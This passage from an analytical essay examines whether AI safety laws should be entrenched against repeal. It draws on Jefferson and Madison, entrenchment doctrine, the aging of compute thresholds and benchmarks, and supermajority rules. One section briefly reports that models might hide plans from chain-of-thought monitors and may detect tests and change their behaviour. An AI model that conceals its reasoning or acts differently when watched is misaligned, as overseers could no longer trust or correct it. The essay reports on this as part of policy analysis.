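Some of the harm from a needless rule is permanent, not temporary as Premise 2 claims. Suppose an AI system would have discovered a medicine that could save 10,000 lives a year, and an unnecessary training limit delays it by three years. A later majority that lifts the limit cannot bring back the 30,000 people who died because of the delay. Sunstein argues more generally that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in one direction, and that either option in a decision may lead to serious irreversible harm.

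Nuclear power can be seen as either a source of irreversible harm or a way to prevent it. Sunstein mentions the worry that cutting fossil fuel use would make countries more dependent on nuclear energy, which has irreversible dangers of its own. Winter and Bullock emphasize the opposite error, arguing that excessive regulation of nuclear plants kept countries burning dirtier fuels and that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from the resulting air pollution. On either account, a regulator could not have identified the safe choice just by asking which option was irreversible.

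In the formula, permanent losses from delay raise *B*. If *B* is 60 instead of 20, the harm from entrenchment at *p* = 5% rises from 7.6 to 22.8, well above the gain of 10. Supporters can reply that extinction would kill every future patient too, so *L* should still be far larger than *B*. That reply is fair, but it depends on the size of the loss, not its permanence. If both errors can do permanent damage, lawmakers cannot decide which to fear more on the basis of irreversibility alone.

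Climate economists faced the same problem. According to Sunstein, Fisher concluded that it is unclear in the abstract whether uncertainty about warming favours spending early on emission cuts, to avoid permanent damage, or waiting, to avoid permanent costs. The answer depended on estimates of both, as it does for AI.

### Would extinction be the end of democracy too?

The asymmetry argument has a version for people who care most about majority rule. Democratic correctability is valuable because it lets later majorities govern themselves, and extinction would leave no later majorities. So a democrat should accept some limits on what the next majority can do if they make it more likely that later ones will exist. Collective decisions depend on survival even more than on the settled voting procedures that Holmes defended, so this version could extend his argument from procedures to substantive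 safety rules.

Thompson's theory gives this some support. He proposes that present generations act as trustees of the democratic process and try to ensure that future citizens keep "competent control over their collective decision-making". An AI system that killed those citizens, or put a small group permanently in charge of them, would end that control. But a trustee who ties future citizens to today's technical rules also reduces their control. A detailed code of tests and audits fits the theory much less well than a narrow rule against building systems that nobody could shut down.

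Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a somewhat similar conflict in March 2021, in the Neubauer case, a challenge by young climate activists and others to the country's 2019 climate law. The law set detailed emission targets only up to 2030. The court reasoned that Germany would use up so much of its remaining carbon budget by then that later cuts would have to be drastic and would severely restrict people's freedom. It ordered the legislature to set out the reductions after 2030 in more detail.

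Supporters of entrenchment can take from Neubauer the principle that a present majority must not use up the freedom of later ones. However, the court did not fix the targets itself. The legislature tightened them within months, and in 2024 it loosened how the law applied to individual sectors, both times by amending an ordinary statute. The judges also had advantages that judges ruling on AI would lack. Germany's constitution expressly requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life for future generations, and a carbon budget shows roughly how much each year's emissions take from later years. Nobody can calculate how much safety remains after a government relaxes an AI testing rule. Opponents of entrenchment could also cite the decision, since the court objected to one generation restricting the freedom of the next.

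### Emergencies as an excuse

A government could use the same four premises to entrench almost anything. Suppose its leaders claim that losing the AI race to an authoritarian rival would be permanent, because the winner could use AI to make its rule impossible to overthrow. They could then entrench a ban on AI safety regulation, arguing that the ban might save the country's freedom and would do little harm if it proved unnecessary. Another government could entrench surveillance of every AI researcher. If the claimed loss is large enough, the argument works even when *p* is based on little more than suspicion.

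One protection is to require specific evidence before a claim of catastrophe can justify unusual powers. American courts already do this when the government tries to block a publication in advance. As Mark and Scher explain, the government must show that the speech poses a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety, and a law that classified AI research as secret might survive only if a court agreed that misaligned AI met this test. Lawmakers could hold proposals for entrenchment to the same standard, so that a claim of irreparable loss would not be enough on its own. Supporters would have trouble showing that the threat is immediate, because they want to entrench a rule years before the danger arrives, while legislators can still agree on it, and the evidence of danger is weakest at that point.

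## What is the dead-hand objection, and can it be answered?

If lawmakers entrench an AI safety rule years before the danger arrives, the rule will govern many people who had no part in adopting it. The dead-hand objection to this can be any of three complaints. The first is that the living never consented to the rule. The second is that one generation has taken power from another by requiring more votes to repeal the rule than it needed to pass it. The third is a prediction that citizens will stop accepting a rule they cannot revise. An answer to one of these complaints often doesn't answer the others.

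### Jefferson's nineteen years

In a letter to James Madison dated 6 September 1789, Thomas Jefferson asked whether one generation may bind another. He started from the principle that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and take its income but do not own it. He argued that a landholder has no right to run up debts that consume the land's income for generations, because the land would then belong to the dead. A society has no such right either, because it has only the combined rights of its members. Jefferson extended the argument to laws and concluded that every law and every constitution naturally expires when the generation that made it has gone.

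To find the expiry date, Jefferson used a mortality table by the French naturalist Buffon that listed the ages at death of 23,994 people. He imagined a society in which 23,994 people are born every year and die at those ages. It would always have 617,703 inhabitants, 348,417 of them over 21. He then asked how long it would take for half of the adults alive on a given day to die.

Because this society never changes in size or age structure, the adults who are still alive after *T* years will be exactly as numerous as the people who are older than 21 + *T* today. If *N*(*x*) is the number of people older than *x*, Jefferson's term is the value of *T* for which

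*N*(21 + *T*) = ½ × *N*(21).

*T* is the age of the median adult minus 21. Buffon's table gave 18 years and 8 months, which Jefferson rounded up to 19 years. *T* grows as people live longer. If everyone lived to exactly 80, the median adult would be 50½ and a law could last 29½ years.

Jefferson counted all surviving adults, but a law's surviving supporters would lose their majority sooner. In the society where everyone lives to 80, one adult in 59 dies each year and a new adult replaces them. If 55% of adults of every age support a law and nobody changes their mind, the original supporters will no longer be a majority of adults after about five years. If two-thirds supported the law, it would take about fifteen years. On Jefferson's reasoning, a rule with very broad support could fairly last longer than one that barely passed, though not forever.

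Jefferson also foresaw the reply that later people can simply repeal what they dislike. He thought a power of repeal was worth much less than automatic expiry, because representation is unequal, factions take over legislatures and bribery corrupts them. The capture argument for entrenchment draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts, because its supporters fear that lobbyists will get good rules repealed, while Jefferson feared that they would keep bad ones in force. He later settled for less than expiry, asking in 1816 for a "solemn opportunity" to choose a new form of government every nineteen or twenty years, as quoted in the Wilson Quarterly.

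### Madison's reply

Madison replied on 4 February 1790, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He admired the idea but doubted that anyone could apply it. He argued that the living have a natural right to the earth only in its natural state, and that they owe something for the improvements the dead have made. For example, a debt that paid for repelling an invasion also benefits people not yet born, and nineteen years may be too short to repay it. He thought the burdens a generation hands down should not exceed the benefits, though he admitted that few national debts would meet this test. The legal scholar Ilan Wurman, in the Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, counts the US Constitution among these inherited improvements.

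An AI rule would easily pass Madison's test if it prevented a catastrophe and fail if it was useless, but people who disagree about the danger will also disagree about which kind of rule they have inherited. Also, benefiting from something doesn't always create a duty to preserve it. For example, a town that inherits a bridge can close it even if the town still owes money to the bondholders.

Madison's second argument was about stability. If laws expired on a fixed date, property rights would lapse with them, people would fight over what came next, and property would lose value as the date approached. He added that the obstacles to repealing bad laws would also make it hard to renew good ones. Tremmel (2019), in *Whose constitution?*, replies that constitutions need not supply this stability, because ordinary laws often do. France's civil code, for example, has outlasted most of the country's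 15 constitutions. This is a fair defence of revising constitutions, but not of Jefferson's full proposal, which would have made ordinary laws expire too.

Madison's third argument was that people tacitly consent to an established law unless they openly dissent from it. He wrote that without this assumption, even majority rule would not bind newcomers, because it rests on an original agreement that every member had to accept.

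Tacit consent justifies an ordinary statute better than an entrenched one, because a majority that could repeal a law and leaves it alone has at least tolerated it. If 60% of legislators vote to repeal a rule whose repeal needs two-thirds, they have openly dissented, and the rule stays. Madison could say at most that they have accepted the two-thirds requirement. He did allow that a constitution might demand "a greater proportion" than a simple majority.

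### Disagreement in good faith

Jefferson's objection has less force over the periods that matter most for AI. In the society where everyone lives to 80, more than nine in ten adults five years after a vote would already have been adults when it took place. Gosseries (2025), in *Sovereignty across living generations*, gives two separate reasons why the past should not bind the present. The first is that the dead should not decide for the living, because present decisions no longer affect the dead. The second is that a group's latest decision should replace its earlier ones, even if all of its members are still alive. The second reason would be the main objection to an AI rule entrenched in 2027 and challenged in 2032.

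Precommitment is the usual answer to the second principle, and Waldron's *Law and Disagreement* (1999) includes a story meant to show where it fails. A woman named Bridget has wavered for years between religious faith and doubt. She decides for faith, locks up her theological books and gives a friend the key, with instructions never to return it. Later her doubts come back and she asks for the key. Ulysses is out of his mind when he begs the crew to untie him, but Bridget may be thinking as clearly as she ever did, so a friend who refused would be siding with her faith against her doubts.

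Waldron thinks citizens who disagree about rights are in Bridget's position, except that the two sides are different people. If 55% of voters entrench their view, they disempower the other 45% and anyone that minority might later persuade.

Disagreement about AI risk fits this description well. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the specialists' median estimate of extinction risk from AI was about eight times the superforecasters', and there is no reason to think that either group was panicking or taking bribes. A voter who believes the lower figure can reasonably prefer getting new medicines sooner to limiting AI training. Tremmel distinguishes four cases by whether a provision helps or harms citizens and whether they want to change it. Entrenchment helps them only if they want to drop a provision that is good for them. The two sides of the AI debate cannot agree on whether a limit on training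 would be such a provision.

A supermajority requirement for repeal gives extra weight to votes to keep the rule. If repeal needs a share *r* of the votes, each vote to keep the rule counts for *r*/(1 − *r*) votes to repeal it, which is 1.5 at three-fifths, 2 at two-thirds and 3 at three-quarters. Supporters can defend the extra weight by arguing that wrongly repealing the rule does more harm than wrongly keeping it. But this defence depends on estimates of the danger, and the people whose votes count for less often reject those estimates.

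The case for entrenching AI safety rules is weaker still because new evidence can settle questions about risk more readily than arguments about rights. Tests may show, for example, whether a model can help someone make a weapon. A later majority may therefore know more about the question than the majority that bound it.

### Can a legislature bind its successors?

English and American law have long barred legislatures from entrenching ordinary statutes. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century authority on English law, wrote that an act of Parliament restricting later Parliaments does not bind them. Chief Justice John Marshall repeated the principle in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), writing that one legislature "cannot abridge the powers of a succeeding legislature".

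In 1846 Ohio's legislature "permanently established" the seat of a new county at Canfield, on condition that local people gave land and money for public buildings. The legislature moved the seat to Youngstown in 1874. The people of Canfield sued, and in 1880 the US Supreme Court ruled against them. Under the same doctrine, if an AI statute said that Congress could repeal it only by a two-thirds vote, a later Congress could probably still repeal the whole statute, including that requirement, by a simple majority.

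Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued in *Legislative Entrenchment: A Reappraisal* (2002) that courts should abandon the doctrine that one legislature cannot bind its successors. They found no good basis for it in the Constitution, and they pointed out that legislatures constrain their successors all the time, through treaties and new agencies, for example. *Fletcher v. Peck* illustrates their point. Right after stating the doctrine, Marshall held that Georgia could not take back land sold to speculators by an earlier legislature, even though many of that legislature's members had taken bribes. It seems odd that a corrupt sale can bind later legislatures when an honest statute cannot.

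The law professors John C. Roberts and Erwin Chemerinsky replied in 2003 that the Constitution gives every Congress the same legislative power, so a Congress that reduced its successors' power by statute would in effect be changing the Constitution without amending it. John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport, in *Symmetric Entrenchment* (2003), objected mainly to letting a bare majority pass a law that only a supermajority can repeal. They defended entrenchment when passing the law requires the same supermajority as repealing it.

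The mismatch would be dangerous in AI policy. Suppose a party with 51 of 100 seats expects to lose the next election. It could pass a ban on state AI laws and require 67 votes to repeal it. The other party, knowing this, would try to entrench its own safety code first. Under McGinnis and Rappaport's condition, neither party could entrench its law without winning over some of its opponents.

Many existing ways to bind a successor government also let it change course at a price. In the 1980s, federal regulators promised favourable accounting treatment to savings banks that took over failing ones. Congress ended the treatment in 1989. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for damages for breaking its promise, although Congress had been free to change the law. A government could protect an AI rule in a similar way by promising to compensate developers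 who had built the required safeguards if it later dropped the rule. A simple majority could still repeal the rule, but the government would have to pay the developers.

### Binding one generation to protect the next

An entrenched rule burdens later generations, but it may also protect them. Gosseries (2008), in *Constitutions and Future Generations*, called constitutions "double-edged swords" because the guarantees that protect future people from earlier generations also restrict future people's sovereignty.

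The case for a rigid rule is clearest with three generations. Suppose parents entrench a ban on AI systems that cannot be shut down. Their children want to lift it because they would get the benefits, while the grandchildren would face most of the danger. The ban limits the children's freedom to protect the grandchildren's. Gosseries (2014), in *The intergenerational case for constitutional rigidity*, examined how far concern for later generations can justify making constitutions hard to change. He distinguished the rigidity a generation imposes on itself from the rigidity it imposes on others, and he treated the second as a problem even where it has a justification.

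This argument works best for harms that arrive slowly. People who burn coal, for example, may die before the worst of the warming. But if an AI catastrophe would follow within a few years of repealing a safety rule, the majority that repealed it would suffer too. That gives the majority a strong reason to be careful, although its members might still risk their own lives and those of later generations.

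Supporters of entrenchment can also answer that every generation constrains the next, whether or not it entrenches rules. If a government lets a developer publish dangerous model weights, no later vote can reverse the release. Gosseries, in *Can We Rule the Future*, treats ruling future people as only one way of affecting them, and connects the demand for democratic legitimacy to ruling. On that view, publishing the weights might harm later people without ruling them, but it could still be a worse wrong than ruling them through entrenched law.

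In his 2025 article, Gosseries limits his own defence of rigid constitutions. He argues that a generation may have a duty to hand down certain institutions, but should not expect its successors to feel bound by them as a matter of legitimacy. The successors might still follow the amendment rules they inherited, because ignoring them would cause instability. If he is right, a legislature in 2027 may be justified in making an AI rule hard to repeal, but a later majority that repealed it without following the amendment rules would not wrong the people who wrote it.

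### How an unrevisable rule loses acceptance

The complaint about legitimacy is a claim about how people will behave. Public opinion moves against a rule, and a majority tries to repeal it lawfully and fails. Officials then look for ways around it, such as exemptions, generous interpretations or weak enforcement. Opponents and defenders go to court, and the losing side begins to distrust the judges as well as the rule. Eventually some people or governments openly refuse to comply, and others see that they can too.

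Britain's Parliament has both bypassed and repealed a supermajority requirement. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act of 2011 let the House of Commons call an early election by a two-thirds vote of all its members. In October 2019, after the government had failed three times to reach two-thirds, Parliament passed a separate statute by simple majority that set an election for December. It repealed the 2011 act in 2022.

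Honduras's 1982 constitution limited presidents to one term and forbade any amendment of that limit. In 2009 soldiers flew President Manuel Zelaya out of the country after he tried to hold a vote on calling a constituent assembly, which his opponents saw as a step towards his re-election. In 2015 the Supreme Court set aside both the term limit and the clause protecting it. President Juan Orlando Hernández then won a second term in 2017, though the opposition disputed the result.

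Defiance of Prohibition was open. New York, for example, repealed its own enforcement law in 1923, ten years before the states ratified the repeal of the constitutional ban on alcohol.

None of these cases isolates the effect of entrenchment. Many Americans would have kept drinking even if Prohibition had been an ordinary statute. The British government wanted an election, and the two-thirds rule was an obstacle. In Honduras, the sitting president gained the most from the court's decision. Officials clearly evade entrenched rules, but it is much harder to show that they do so because citizens no longer regard the rules as legitimate.

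Studies of many constitutions give somewhat better evidence. Gosseries notes that the average written constitution lasts less than 20 years. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) that constitutions tend to last longer when they are easier to amend. This fits the legitimacy complaint, although many constitutions end in coups or wars that have little to do with their amendment rules.

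Other evidence supports Madison, who thought that frequent revision would deprive a government of the respect that comes with age. In survey experiments on "constitutional veneration" published in 2016, James Zink and Christopher Dawes found that Americans were less willing to support a policy when it required changing a constitution. Some people may therefore accept an entrenched rule simply because it is part of the constitution.

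People may need a fair hearing more than the power to repeal a rule by simple majority. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, defines legitimacy as a widespread belief among those subject to power that it is rightfully exercised. He draws on the psychologist Tom Tyler's finding that people more readily accept decisions that go against them when the authorities explain their reasons clearly. Abiri therefore wants regulation to guarantee people a "credible second look", through accessible challenges, impartial review and effective redress. He writes mostly about the power of AI systems and the companies that run them, so applying his argument to entrenched statutes is an extrapolation. If it holds, the public could continue to accept an entrenched AI rule for some time, as long as critics could challenge it regularly and receive serious answers.

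An AI rule would also be unlikely to fail the way Prohibition did, because only a few companies train frontier models, whereas millions of people could make or buy alcohol. The more likely danger is that those companies would find loopholes and that an agency with little political support would stop looking for them.

### A rule that protects later choices

The complaint about unequal power is much weaker if lawmakers entrench only the narrow rule that Thompson's trustees could defend, a ban on AI systems that nobody could shut down. Such a ban may leave later people with more control over their future than they would have without it.

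However, lawmakers can claim that almost any rule protects future choices. Tremmel reports a study by the legal scholar Yaniv Roznai, who found irrevocable clauses in 28% of 735 past and present constitutions. Fewer than 30% of the clauses in force since the Second World War concerned basic rights. The clauses more often protected a system of government, which in some countries was a monarchy.

People born after the vote did not consent even to a good rule. This complaint is weak on its own, because nobody born into a country consented to its ordinary laws or to majority rule either. But a simple majority can repeal an ordinary law and not an entrenched one, so the complaint is strongest when it is about unequal power.

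The legitimacy complaint depends on what later citizens believe. They might resent a ban that protects them if they think the danger is imaginary, and Waldron would add that they might think so in good faith. A narrow ban reduces the problem, because people can support it without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. Few people who expect AI to be safe want systems that nobody can turn off, but many of them would object to a compute threshold. Even the narrow ban needs a definition of "shut down", and if lawmakers entrench a technical definition along with the ban, later citizens can't correct the part most likely to be wrong.

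## Would entrenched rules preserve mistaken technical judgments?

A ban on AI systems that nobody can shut down depends on one technical definition, but most AI safety laws depend on several, including a threshold that determines which models they cover. The EU's AI Act sets this threshold at 10²⁵ computing operations, and California's SB 53 sets it at 10²⁶. Both are ordinary legislation, so lawmakers can still correct the numbers.

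### What a compute threshold measures

An operation here is one addition or multiplication. Training a language model takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of weights in the model and *D* is the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data. In 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

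Lawmakers use the amount of computation used to train a model as a stand-in for what it can do, partly because developers can estimate that amount before training begins. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that the AI Act relies on this, since developers have to allocate computing resources in advance. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that if a law instead applied to any model with dangerous abilities, developers would have a reason not to look for them.

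Both numbers were rough guesses at where the frontier lay. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European threshold should single out the most advanced models. Very few models were above it when negotiators agreed on it in December 2023. The figure of 10²⁶ in SB 53 had appeared first in President Biden's executive order and then in SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Supporters of SB 1047 wanted to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that no research had found models of that size especially likely to cause a catastrophe.

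### Who can change the number

The AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art (European Commission, *Article 51*, text as of 27 July 2026). The Commission does this by delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within a few months. A model above the threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. The company can try to show that it doesn't (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025), and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

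The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) leaves changes to its definitions to the legislature. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from January 2027, but it can only recommend changes. An earlier draft let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists removing that power as one of the concessions to the bill's opponents.

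SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the bill's compute threshold starting in 2027. However, the bill covered only models that also cost more than $100 million to train, and *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 law review note, points out that the agency could not lower that figure. As computing became cheaper, powerful models would increasingly have cost less than $100 million to train and fallen outside the law, whatever the agency did with the compute threshold.

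The Commission can change the European threshold for "systemic" AI models without a new statute, but that doesn't guarantee that it will. France and Germany were already pushing for a higher threshold by July 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). The Commission listed a review among its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). In April, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months and found the Commission still uncommitted (2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The July text still has 10²⁵, though the Commission may have had good reasons to wait, since companies need to know which rules will apply to them.

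### How quickly 10²⁶ goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁶ / *r*ᵗ after *t* years.

| Years from now | Threefold fall each year | Sixfold fall each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
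| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²² |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ |

Even at the slower rate, a developer could match the original model after five years with 0.4% of the threshold.

The threefold rate is close to the best-known estimate. Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months). That is a 2.8-fold fall each year (range: 1.8 to 5.3), so the rate in the sixfold column is slightly above their range. Amodei guessed in early 2025 that the rate was about fourfold.

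The bottom rows of the table are the least reliable. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that most of the measured gains came from methods that help large models much more than small ones. If so, a small model might never match one trained with 10²⁶ operations. Another limitation is that Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to whether they can help someone make a weapon.

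The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 is still some evidence that the problem is real. Its developer used an estimated 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train it, about 3% of the Californian threshold and less than a third of the European one. But it outscored frontier models from a few months earlier on one general benchmark, according to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*.

Whether lawmakers should raise or lower the compute threshold depends on which models they want to cover. If they want to cover every model with a certain dangerous capability, the threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient. If they want to cover only the most advanced models, it has to rise, because developers keep spending more on training. At fourfold growth a year, roughly what the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024, the largest training runs would go from 10²⁶ to 10²⁹ operations in five years.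 If the computation needed for a given capability fell about 250-fold over the same period, the thresholds for the two aims would end up about 250,000 times apart.

Entrenchment would block only one of these corrections. If a constitution imposed duties on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the legislature could still pass an ordinary statute covering smaller models, unless the constitution forbade it. But it could not exempt larger models that had turned out to be harmless. The number of companies subject to the duties could grow quickly. In a 2024 report cited by the same law review note, the Center for a New American Security projected that the cost of a 10²⁶-operation training run would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. At that rate, it would be about $6 million in 2034, and rules written for a few very large companies would also apply to small ones.

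### Computation after training

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason in writing before answering. Models of this kind usually do better when they reason for longer, which takes more computation. A model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so ten thousand tokens of reasoning take about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations and a million take about 2 × 10¹⁷. The longer attempt may solve problems that the shorter one can't, but the law treats them the same because computation used after training doesn't count towards either threshold.

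Cheap improvements after the main training run have a similar effect. Tom Davidson and colleagues found in 2023 that most of the techniques they surveyed, such as giving a model tools, improved test results by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. If the computation required falls threefold each year, a fivefold gain is equivalent to moving almost a year and a half down the table. Ball and Ramakrishnan also mention systems that run many small models in parallel. Each model could be below the threshold even if the whole system was dangerous.

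Lawmakers must also decide what counts as training. SB 53 includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, so it covers some of the newer methods. The AI Act's recitals also count the computation a developer uses to generate artificial training data, which SB 53 doesn't mention. Neither law deals well with a model that keeps learning while people use it. If every use counted as training, almost any popular model would eventually pass the threshold. To entrench a definition, lawmakers would have to settle such questions before anyone knew which ones would matter.

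### Tests go out of date too

If a legislature replaced the compute threshold with a test of what models can do, even a good test could lose its value faster than the threshold would. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch had corrected the problem set in between, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the corrections can't explain most of a rise that large. A 2025 law requiring a licence for any model that scored above 50% would have looked very demanding. About 14 months later, regulators could no longer have used the score to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one.

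OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether models can fix real software bugs, in February 2026 after finding that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of those (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole test) had faulty checks that rejected correct answers. A law that relied on the score could therefore have overrated a model that remembered the answers and underrated one whose correct answers were rejected.

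Methods of supervising models can also become less useful. Developers read a model's written reasoning for signs that it plans to deceive them or break rules. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), more than 40 researchers warned that future models might not reveal their plans there. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its newest model's written reasoning had become less monitorable. If lawmakers had entrenched a duty to monitor written reasoning in 2025, companies could still comply with it, but it would protect the public less. Recent models can also detect when someone is testing them and change their behavior, as Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. A fixed testing procedure may therefore become less informative even if a company follows it honestly.

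### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose basing safety duties on who the developer is instead of on the properties of a particular model. Their sample wording would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development last year, or plans to this year. They expect such a threshold to need fewer updates, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. Legislators without technical training can also follow company spending more easily than model properties.

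This approach could cover dangers that model-based rules miss, such as a company failing to protect a secret training method from foreign spies or hiring someone who sabotages its safety systems. It also avoids disputes about when an updated model counts as a new one.

Companies could try to split their spending among subsidiaries to stay under a spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and employment law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that with so few frontier developers this would be easy to spot. They are more worried that dangerous capabilities will spread to companies well behind the frontier. The table suggests that this worry is serious. If the computing needed for a capability falls to a third each year and the price of computing stays the same, a capability that takes $1 billion of training today would cost about $4 million in five years.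 A spending threshold is therefore better at identifying frontier companies than dangerous models.

SB 53 already combines the two approaches. Its heavier duties apply only to frontier-model developers whose annual revenues, including those of their affiliates, exceed $500 million. A laboratory with billions from investors but no products to sell would be exempt. An entrenched company-based threshold might stay useful for longer, but lawmakers would still need a way to fix gaps like this one.

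### A fixed aim with adjustable numbers

Another option is to entrench only the rule's purpose and let an agency set the numbers. The AI Act has this structure, though it is not entrenched. The statute targets models with "high-impact capabilities", and the threshold of 10²⁵ operations is just one way to identify them. A constitutional version might forbid companies from releasing a model that poses a serious risk of mass death, and let officials choose the tests.

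Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. According to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, Parliament had in mind steam engines that weighed up to 14 tons, but the rules applied equally to the much lighter cars of the 1880s and 1890s. Parliament did not exempt light vehicles until 1896, even though a simple majority could have done so at any time. A law that required vehicles to travel at a safe speed might have remained suitable for longer.

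But vague laws have failed too. The US Steamboat Act of 1838 required "suitable" lifeboats and left each inspector to decide what that meant. At least 70 people died in the *Henry Clay* disaster of 1852. The steamboat was carrying about 500 passengers and had two lifeboats, apparently with an inspector's approval. Congress passed a more detailed law within five weeks. In 1871 it created a national inspection service with power to make safety rules, which, according to the note, ended the need for further large reforms.

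A broad aim gives power to the people who interpret it. Suppose the constitution forbids models that pose a "serious risk". A court could make the rule useless by demanding proof of past harm, or an agency could stop most AI research by counting any conceivable contribution to an attack as a serious risk. Either could change what the rule means in practice without a vote, and the legislature could not rewrite the phrase by simple majority. Voters would have even less control if the agency were independent of elected politicians.

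Congress faced a similar problem with the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, which banned "misbranded" medicines. In *United States v. Johnson* (1911), a case about a seller who had advertised a cancer cure, the Supreme Court held that the ban covered false statements about a medicine's ingredients but not false claims that it worked. In 1912, Congress passed an ordinary statute extending the ban to fraudulent claims about a medicine's effects. If the 1906 wording had been in the Constitution, this change would have required a constitutional amendment.

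Entrenching a precise number leaves officials little discretion, but the number will probably become wrong. A broad aim is likely to stay sensible for longer, though citizens may lose control over what it means.

### Approving changes in advance

One way to limit officials' discretion is to approve a range of changes beforehand. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical software through "predetermined change control plans". A manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what risks they could create. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, the maker of a program that finds tumours in scans might be allowed to retrain it on images from new scanners, as long as the retrained program still finds at least 95% of tumours in a fixed set of test images. Any change outside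 the plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new review.

A legislature could treat its own regulator the same way. For a rule aimed at a fixed capability, it could start the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and have an agency divide it each year by the measured gain in training efficiency, with the divisor kept between two and six. After five years the threshold would be between 1.3 × 10²² and 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations. That range is wide, but the agency could not quietly abolish the rule by setting the threshold at 10³⁰, and courts could check whether it had followed the formula.

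The agency would still need a way to measure efficiency, and its tests would go out of date, as FrontierMath did. The FDA also has an easier job. According to Rost, it had authorized more than 1,250 AI devices by early 2025, but most were narrow systems whose performance its reviewers could assess, and none used generative AI.

Advance approval also works only for changes that someone foresaw. A plan written in 2023 would probably have let the regulator adjust the compute threshold, but it might well not have covered models that improve by reasoning for longer. Once o1 appeared, the regulator would have had to ask the legislature for a new power. If changing the plan took a two-thirds vote, a minority of legislators could have blocked it.

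## How do constitutional clauses and supermajority requirements hold a rule in place?

A supermajority requirement protects a rule by giving a minority a veto over its repeal. If a chamber has *n* members and repeal takes *k* votes, any *n* − *k* + 1 members can stop it. In a chamber of 300, stopping repeal takes 150 members if repeal needs a majority of the seats, 121 if it needs three-fifths, and 101 if it needs two-thirds. A group just large enough to do this is called a blocking minority. Its members don't have to agree on why they want to keep the rule, and some may only want a concession on something else before they vote for repeal. If the requirement counts all seats instead of votes cast, they can block repeal without voting.

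A very small group can block a proposal that has to pass in several places at once. In 2025 Missouri's Republican legislators proposed requiring citizen-led amendments to the state constitution to win in all eight congressional districts, not just statewide. No other state has so high a standard (Lieb 2026, *Missouri proposal would create nation's toughest standard for citizen-led constitutional amendments*). The districts have roughly equal populations, so with equal turnout, half the voters in one district, about 6% of the state's voters, could defeat an amendment that everyone else supported.

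Some constitutions rely on delay instead. Sweden's parliament can amend the constitution by simple majority, but it must vote twice, with an election in between. If supporters of a repeal had a 40% chance of controlling each parliament, and the results were independent, they would control two in a row only 16% of the time. The real figure would be higher, because a party that wins one election often wins the next. A majority that lasts through an election can pass the repeal, whereas under a supermajority rule a minority can block it for as long as it keeps enough seats.

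### The United States and Germany

The US and German constitutions both require two-thirds votes to amend them. Americans have amended theirs 27 times since 1789, and Germans have amended theirs more than 60 times since 1949.

| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| National vote | Two-thirds of those voting in each chamber of Congress | Two-thirds of all members of the Bundestag, the elected chamber (420 of 630) |
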